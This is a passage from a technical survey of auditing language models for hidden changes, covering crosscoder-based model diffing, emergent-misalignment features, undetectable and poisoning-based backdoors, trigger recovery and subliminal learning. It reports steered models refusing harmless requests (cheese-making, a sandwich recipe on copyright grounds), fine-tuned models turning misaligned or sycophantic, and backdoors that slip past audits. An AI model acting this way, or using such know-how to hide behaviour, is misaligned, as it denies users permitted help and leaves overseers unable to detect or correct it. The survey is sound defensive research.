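| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, tuned further on medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
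| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, tuned further with RL | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK also reduced the number of base-only features in Gemma from 1,437 to 5. But the drop in tuned-only features from 3,176 to 134 overstates the correction. When Minder and colleagues sorted features by latent scaling instead of vector length, with a ratio limit of 0.4, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 features specific to the chat model and the L1 crosscoder had 201. BatchTopK therefore finds more real differences, but many of them miss the strict limit on length.

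The last two rows are less encouraging. Comparing vector lengths identified no tuned-only features after further training on medicine or reasoning, but latent scaling with a looser limit of 0.6 identified 158 for medicine and 22 for reasoning. An auditor checking one late stage of post-training is in a similar situation, so an empty tuned-only list would be weak evidence that the stage changed nothing.

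#### How much of the change the features explain

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the tuned version of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the features with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence over the first few tokens of a reply by 50%, while adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest relative norms reduced it no more than the others did.

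Using every feature closed 78% of the gap over those first tokens but only 59% over whole replies. For whole replies, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. An auditor who reads every feature could therefore miss much of what changed.

Many of the tuned-only features in Gemma are easy to interpret. Some respond to different reasons for refusing, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks that stereotype a group. Others respond to jokes, false statements by the user, requests for a summary, and questions about the model's own experiences. When the researchers strengthened the feature for dangerous requests and asked how to make cheese, the model at first declined, citing safety precautions. When they strengthened the feature for stereotypes, it warned about stereotypes. In both cases, the model eventually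 gave some information about making cheese.

About 40% of the tuned-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone recovered at least as much of its behaviour as the most chat-specific half of the features did. An auditor who trained a crosscoder on text without these markers could miss a large part of what chat training changed.

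### Reserving space for differences

BatchTopK removes the false differences, but it still favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models and an exclusive one reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive feature reduces the error more in the model that has it. Choosing the active features separately for each model produced more tuned-only features, but the extra ones were mostly artefacts of the separate selection.

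Two methods from 2026 reserve part of the dictionary for differences.

#### Models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves 5% of the features for each model and shares the other 90%. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, each model gets about 6,500 exclusive features. An exclusive feature has no decoder vector in the other model, so training cannot gradually turn it into a shared one.

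The method works on models with different architectures, which have no weight diff. This could help an auditor who can't access the base model but can compare the suspect model with another developer's. The two models may split text into different tokens, so the procedure first matches stretches of text. If one model tokenizes "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure pairs the activations at "1989" with those at "9", the last token of the split version. It aligned more than 99% of sample texts.

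Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of models and tested the most interesting features by steering with their decoder vectors.

| Model | Compared with | Exclusive feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about topics such as Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers |
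| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism | Claims that the United States is superior | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal over copyright | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce protected text |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | ChatGPT identity | States that it is ChatGPT | Not described |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda | Less censorship |

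For the first two features, a language model rated replies to 30 prompts at different steering strengths. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. The researchers also translated features between models with a separately trained linear map. The translated main features did not produce similar behaviour in the other model, as expected if they were exclusive to their own.

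The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they did not know about this one. Subtracting the feature mostly made the model invent text, so the feature seems to control refusal rather than memory of protected works.

Most of the exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the useful ones, the researchers had a language model describe the features and flag any that might be harmful, then tested promising candidates by steering. In an artificial test with known concepts, reserving space helped the crosscoder find more of the exclusive ones, but usually produced more false alarms too. That is a reasonable trade for an auditor who has the resources to check the candidates.

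"Exclusive" also has a narrow meaning here. Llama can discuss the Chinese government's positions, but it has no single direction that works like Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken report finding "mirror features" in preliminary experiments that compared a base model with its own fine-tuned version. These are presumably near-copies of one concept that appear in both exclusive sets. When two models hardly differ, the crosscoder still has thousands of places reserved for exclusive features, and training can easily fill them with copies of common concepts.

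#### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapt the idea to exactly that comparison. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that can describe a difference, and give those features a smaller share of the active places than the shared ones. They also add a third term to the loss:

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j · (d_j,tuned − d_j,base)‖²

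The sum covers only the non-shared features, so these have to explain the difference between the two activations. In the ordinary loss, a small change contributes little because the error in the full activations is much larger. The new term subtracts what the models have in common, which makes the small change count. (A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences alone.)

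The training text also helps bring out the differences between the models. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half and the tuned model the other half. Both models then processed all the prompts and answers. If fine-tuning made a model keep mentioning cakes, its answers would supply text about cakes even if the auditor had never thought of the subject. The two models' answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The default mixture also included the fine-tuning data when it was available. An outside auditor may not have that data, but the researchers report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

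They tested ten model organisms:

- two with false beliefs, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas
- one that hints at the word "gold" without saying it
- one that learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers
- six with emergent misalignment, from training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports

For each, they examined the three non-shared features whose decoder lengths differed most in favour of the tuned model. A method succeeded if it found a feature that had the expected effect when steered and was strongest on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. (The paper gives both figures for one of them.)

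Steering with the baking model's feature succeeded. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, and adding the feature made it agree. In the model that hides the word "gold", steering produced riddles and refusals but not the word itself. The word did appear in the texts where the feature was strongest. The cat feature had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

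Kassem and colleagues then gave a language model five of these texts and two steered replies from each organism, and asked what the fine-tuning was for. Its scores were about as good as the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat model, where the Lens did better. The Lens had the advantage of an agent that could question the fine-tuned model. None of the ten organisms had a conventional backdoor, so this comparison doesn't show whether either method would find one.

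A method designed to find small differences might report differences that don't exist. As a check, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. For every non-shared feature, one decoder's share of the combined length was between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This is an easy test, because two identical models have no difference in activations for the new loss term to fit. A harder test would compare the tuned model with a version that keeps a random half of the weight diff and doubles it. Their activations would differ but their measured behaviour often would not, so any strong non-shared feature would be either a false alarm or a sign that deleting the other half had caused damage the benchmarks missed.

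### Detecting a change of character

Emergent misalignment spreads well beyond the topic of the training data, so it is a useful test of whether model diffing can reveal a broad change in a model's character. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in 2025 with sparse autoencoders. According to Kassem and colleagues, Wang's team measured how active each feature was in the base and tuned models across a dataset, ranked the features by the difference, and searched roughly the top 1,000 for personas. They found a "misaligned persona" feature that could control the behaviour.

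The direction behind this feature exists in both models, but it is reliably active only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a character that the base model could already represent. Sorting features by decoder length could easily miss such a change, since a feature that both models represent equally well counts as shared. Comparing how often the feature is active in each model can reveal the change.

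Delta-Crosscoder gave similar results on the six misaligned models. In each, it found one feature that controlled misbehaviour and another that controlled refusals. Adding the misbehaviour feature made even the base model misbehave. In models trained on bad medical advice, this feature often produced risky financial tips or other harmful suggestions instead of medical ones, which suggests that it represents something broader than the training data. Subtracting it from the tuned models reduced their misbehaviour, but the effect was weaker than that of adding it to the base model.

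This is good evidence that a single feature can connect bad behaviour on many topics, a connection that an auditor reading replies one at a time might miss. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals. The researchers knew that the models were misaligned, which makes it easier to recognize the right feature in a list of 1,000. A model trained to maximize its reward-model score may also lack a ready-made persona of this kind.

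### What a crosscoder can miss

A crosscoder learns only from the text it processes. If a backdoor's trigger occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, 100 million training tokens will probably not contain it, and no feature will form for the triggered behaviour. Including text written by the tuned model helps the crosscoder find behaviours that appear on ordinary prompts, but does little for a backdoor that needs a trigger. WeightWatch avoids this problem because it takes its directions from the weights, though interpreting those directions still requires suitable text.

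Even if a concept appears in the text, the crosscoder may not learn a feature for it. Suppose a rare concept occurs on one token in a million and a feature for it would reduce the error by 10 each time, while a common concept occurs on one token in a thousand and its feature would reduce the error by 0.1. Averaged over all tokens, the rare feature reduces the error by 0.00001 and the common one by 0.0001, so training would be more likely to produce the common one. Minder and colleagues found that features specific to one model tended to be active more often than shared features, which is what we would expect if the crosscoders had failed to learn the rarer model-specific ones. In the artificial test by Jiralerspong and Bricken, crosscoders of every design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

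Fine-tuning can also change what a model does with its existing features. For example, a model could become sycophantic by learning to agree whenever its feature for false statements by the user is active. If the base model already had both that feature and one for agreement, a crosscoder would classify them as shared, and the new connection between them would not be in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is active in new places. Even if an auditor found a new feature for false statements, the tuned model might use it either to correct users or to humour them, so the auditor would have to steer the feature and see what happens.

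Each crosscoder also covers only one layer of one pair of models. For models of one or two billion parameters, Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting activations took eight hours per model on an H100 graphics processor and training took another ten hours on an older A100. For their larger pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100s for a day to collect the activations and one for another day to train each crosscoder. They then used about 500,000 queries to a language model to describe and flag the features. An auditor examining every stage of an eight-stage pipeline would need at least eight crosscoders.

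Training only one crosscoder per stage may miss some features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder with three random seeds. The broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but the feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two, as did some narrower features, such as those for official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. If a feature has a two-in-three chance of appearing in each independent run, a single crosscoder misses it a third of the time, and three crosscoders all miss it about 4% of the time.

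## What a clean result cannot rule out

A crosscoder can miss a suspicious feature, and every other method of comparing two models can also give a clean result for a model with a hidden behaviour. More text or computing power would fix some of these misses. Others would remain because the behaviour was never in the diff, nobody knows the trigger, or no efficient algorithm can find it.

### Behaviour that was already in the base

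If the base model has a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change the weights responsible for it, those weights cancel in the subtraction. The tuned model still has the backdoor, but the diff doesn't show it. The same applies to sycophancy that the base model learned at an earlier stage of training. An auditor who correctly finds that an update is harmless could therefore still be wrong to conclude that the model is safe.

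Choosing an earlier checkpoint as the base would bring the older behaviour into the diff, along with everything else that changed in between. But someone could also have planted the behaviour in the pretraining data. The weights are random before pretraining, so a diff from that point is practically the whole model. The auditor eventually has to trust some checkpoint for a reason other than a weight comparison, such as a reliable record of how the developer trained it.

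Outside auditors may not have an earlier checkpoint to compare against, and Zhong and Raghunathan found with WeightWatch that analysing the tuned weights alone is an unreliable substitute.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) proposes building a reference model instead, by training a clean model to match the suspect's residual-stream activations on harmless prompts. This training teaches the clean model the suspect's ordinary behaviour but does not push it to learn a hidden one, so the remaining differences between the two models are concentrated on the hidden behaviour. Some of these differences also appear on inputs that do not trigger the behaviour, which makes it easier to search for the trigger.

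The auditor still needs a clean model to start from, and the reference model would probably learn any behavior the suspect model shows on the harmless prompts, which might include sycophancy. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect's may also reveal little, because quite different weights can produce similar activations.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

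A backdoor is undetectable in the formal sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proven results about such backdoors depend on what the auditor can see.

| | Auditor can only query the model | Auditor can read every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
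| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine networks), or sparse PCA is hard (ReLU networks) |
| Guarantee | Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Nobody can efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor, even with the training data |
| After seeing backdoored inputs | An observer still cannot make new ones | An observer can activate the backdoor on any input |

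The result for auditors who can read the weights is the more alarming of the two, but it covers only a narrow class of models, in which the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. Training a language model normally adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Nobody seems to have proved that a language model can have a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with its weights, but the theorem makes it hard to assume that this is impossible.

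Retraining on clean data isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that every network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss function. The equivalent network keeps working if any single weight changes, and this redundancy protects any backdoor it contains. The proof doesn't cover larger damage, such as resetting half the weights at once.

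Some defences don't depend on detecting a backdoor. A developer could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, though this doesn't help if the client also relies on the developer to design the procedure. Another option is to add random noise to the model's inputs and average the results, but this works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

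#### An auditor with a trusted base

The theorem about queries still holds when the auditor can also query the original model, so comparing the two models' outputs would find nothing, however many prompts the auditor could feasibly run. Logit amplification relies on a backdoor slightly changing the outputs even without the trigger, and the theorem shows that a classifier's backdoor need not do this.

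The guarantee is weaker against an auditor who can read the weights. This auditor still can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide from them that the model contains something extra. An auditor who subtracts the weights of a trusted copy of the original should see that something unusual changed, although they might never learn what triggers the backdoor. The addition would be harder to notice if the same diff also contained ordinary fine-tuning.

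The theorem about readable weights concerns a dishonest developer who tampers with the random numbers used to train a model from scratch. As stated, it doesn't cover an auditor with a trusted base, because that base already contains its random starting weights and replacing them would produce an enormous diff. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar protection, in which the client supplies the random numbers.

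This is the best reply to the theorem for an audit of weight differences, but it only identifies a case the theorem doesn't cover. Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a diff might still be able to hide a backdoor even though the theorem doesn't prove it can. The reply fails completely if the suspected developer also supplied the base, because the backdoor could be in the base.

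#### Whether the assumptions still hold

All of these results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. The query theorem needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In 2026, AI systems made progress on several problems of the kind these results assume are hard. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the systems affected.

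Neither announcement refutes the theorem, which requires only that some one-way function exists. A proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, would refute it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished breakthroughs in late November, but P versus NP remained publicly unsolved.

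The theorem for cosine networks assumes that short vectors are hard to find in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient to use. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptography reviewers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthened the theoretical case for these systems. The theorem's assumption therefore still stands and may be a little safer than before.

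CIRG also mentions OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. The refutation led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. But undetectability requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so an attack can be faster than exponential without breaking the theorem.

The case of ReLU networks is less clear. The result for them assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network (the planted clique problem). CIRG's assessment doesn't address this assumption. Even if the assumption is false, an auditor would still need an algorithm fast enough to run on a real model.

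### Backdoors learned from examples

A developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights has more freedom than one who can only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker limited to adding examples cannot achieve the same protection for the hidden rule that decides which inputs count as triggers.

Suppose an attacker teaches a model the rule by training it on labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. The training procedure is then an efficient way to learn the rule from examples, and an auditor with the same number of examples could run it and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way either.

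Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and the backdoored model had to reply with a fixed hostile sentence whenever a sequence satisfied a secret rule. The easy rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows the ranges across the four models after training on 10,000 trigger examples; chance is 50%. The defender trained a separate model to recognize triggers, using as many labelled examples as the attacker.

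| Secret rule | Attacker, training examples | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Combination of all positions | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models mostly memorized their training examples and couldn't recognize new triggers. The two rules were equally secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy rule.

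This is a strong reply to the idea that any backdoor could be cryptographically hidden, since poisoned data is a common way to install one. But Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. A password is practically impossible to guess without an example of its use, even though one example makes it easy to learn, so the result is compatible with Diff Interpretation Tuning failing to recover access codes. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a separate task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

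#### Finding examples of the trigger

Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the model itself. The triggers required up to ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing method to search for inputs likely to produce the hostile sentence, and used the backdoored model's replies as labels. For triggers of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many. At ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

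The search used the exact hostile sentence as its target, so the auditor would have to know the backdoor's response in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a similar situation in an Alignment Forum post, in which the auditor knows what a backdoored model will do but not when. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, which should be easier to infer than arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

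The training data a model has memorized is a more promising source of examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned data, so methods for extracting memorized text can recover some of it. This text could reveal both the trigger and the response. Their scanner also uses distinctive patterns that a trigger produces in the model's outputs and attention. The scanner may work less well on a backdoor that the model learned without memorizing individual examples.

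A large collection of prompts may not reveal a backdoor if only a few of them contain the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to a model trained on poisoned RLHF data. It separated triggered prompts from others when the collection contained 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it contained 10. The analysis used no labels, whereas Kaneko's defender knew which inputs were triggers.

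*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. An auditor may therefore be able to flag a model as suspicious well before anyone can identify what is wrong with it, and failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that none exists.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

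Subliminal learning limits how much an auditor who doubts the model comparison can learn by reading the training data instead. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs are only number sequences with no reference to the trait. The teacher and student had to share the same starting weights.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the teacher's weight diff, the change that gave it the trait. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·Δ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first update points along

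d = Jᵀ(J·Δ)

and the overlap of this update with the teacher's diff is

Δ · d = ‖J·Δ‖²

A square is never negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the data is about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs also differ from the teacher's for unrelated reasons, so the calculation no longer applies.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, asked whether an auditor could predict this transfer before training the student. Madl proposed a measure called coverage, which is the cosine similarity between d and Δ, and tested it on small networks whose teachers had learned to classify handwritten digits. Each student trained only to match some additional outputs on random noise, yet learned to classify digits well above chance. Coverage predicted the amount of transfer with a rank correlation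 of about 0.95.

An audit that clears any student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's, or whose coverage is low, can miss a pretrained language model that has acquired the trait. Madl removed a named entity, such as a brand, from the training loss, so the student never trained on the name directly. The name's probability on new text still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level.

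The transfer was caused by the output matrix, which converts the model's final activation into a score for each token. The scores of tokens with similar rows in this matrix tend to rise and fall together, so training on tokens similar to a name also raised the name's score. Different pretrained models develop similar relationships between tokens, so the transfer did not depend on shared starting weights.

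Comparing the models after training worked better. Madl released a tool that compares a student with its base and looks for tokens whose probability has risen unusually far, much as Diff Mining does. But a clean result from this tool gives no assurance about conditional behaviours such as sycophancy. When Madl excluded from the loss the words that expressed agreement or correction, the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. The change was mostly in the model's internal layers, and four audits in two model families failed to detect it.

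Madl detected the sycophancy by comparing how often the student agreed with false statements and with true ones. A direct test can therefore succeed where a general scan fails, provided the auditor thinks to test for the behaviour. Otherwise, Madl recommends controlling which teachers and data enter the training pipeline.

The trait must still be somewhere in the student's weight diff, and comparing models can sometimes reveal it, as it did with the model that favored cats after training only on number sequences. For an auditor who suspects subliminal learning, comparing models is therefore more promising than reading the data, but a clean comparison does not show that the trait is absent.

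### How much a clean result should count

"No method found a backdoor" becomes evidence that there is no backdoor only if the methods would probably have found one. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let q be the auditor's probability of a backdoor before the test, d the share of backdoored models that the test detects, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a clean result,

P(backdoor | clean) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

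The numbers below are illustrative, with q = 10% and f = 5%.

| Assumed detection rate | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so a clean result changes nothing.

The detection rate is the hardest number to know. Published rates mostly come from narrowly trained model organisms, whose traces are probably clearer than those in production models. The samples also tend to be small. A method that succeeds on all 20 test models could still miss up to 14% of similar models, at 95% confidence. A developer may also be trying to defeat the audit, and Zhong and Raghunathan say WeightWatch is not robust to this.

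A detection rate averaged over different kinds of backdoor can also mislead. Suppose half of the possible backdoors resemble those in the test models, and the method detects 90% of them. The other half are indistinguishable from clean models by this method, which flags only 5% of them. A clean result then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 5.8%, and about nine tenths of the remaining probability comes from the second half. Repeating the test could never bring the total below about 5.3%.

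A second method helps only if it fails on different models from the first. If two methods each detect 90% of backdoors and make independent errors, two clean results lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.1%. If both miss the same 10%, the probability stays at 1.2%, the same as with one method. Weight-based and activation-based methods sometimes miss different backdoors, but both may fail together when the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

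Developers could help auditors estimate a more realistic detection rate by planting known backdoors in some copies of a model, putting all the copies through the same later training as the released version, and giving them to the auditor without revealing which are clean. The results would still cover only the kinds of backdoor that the developers thought to plant.
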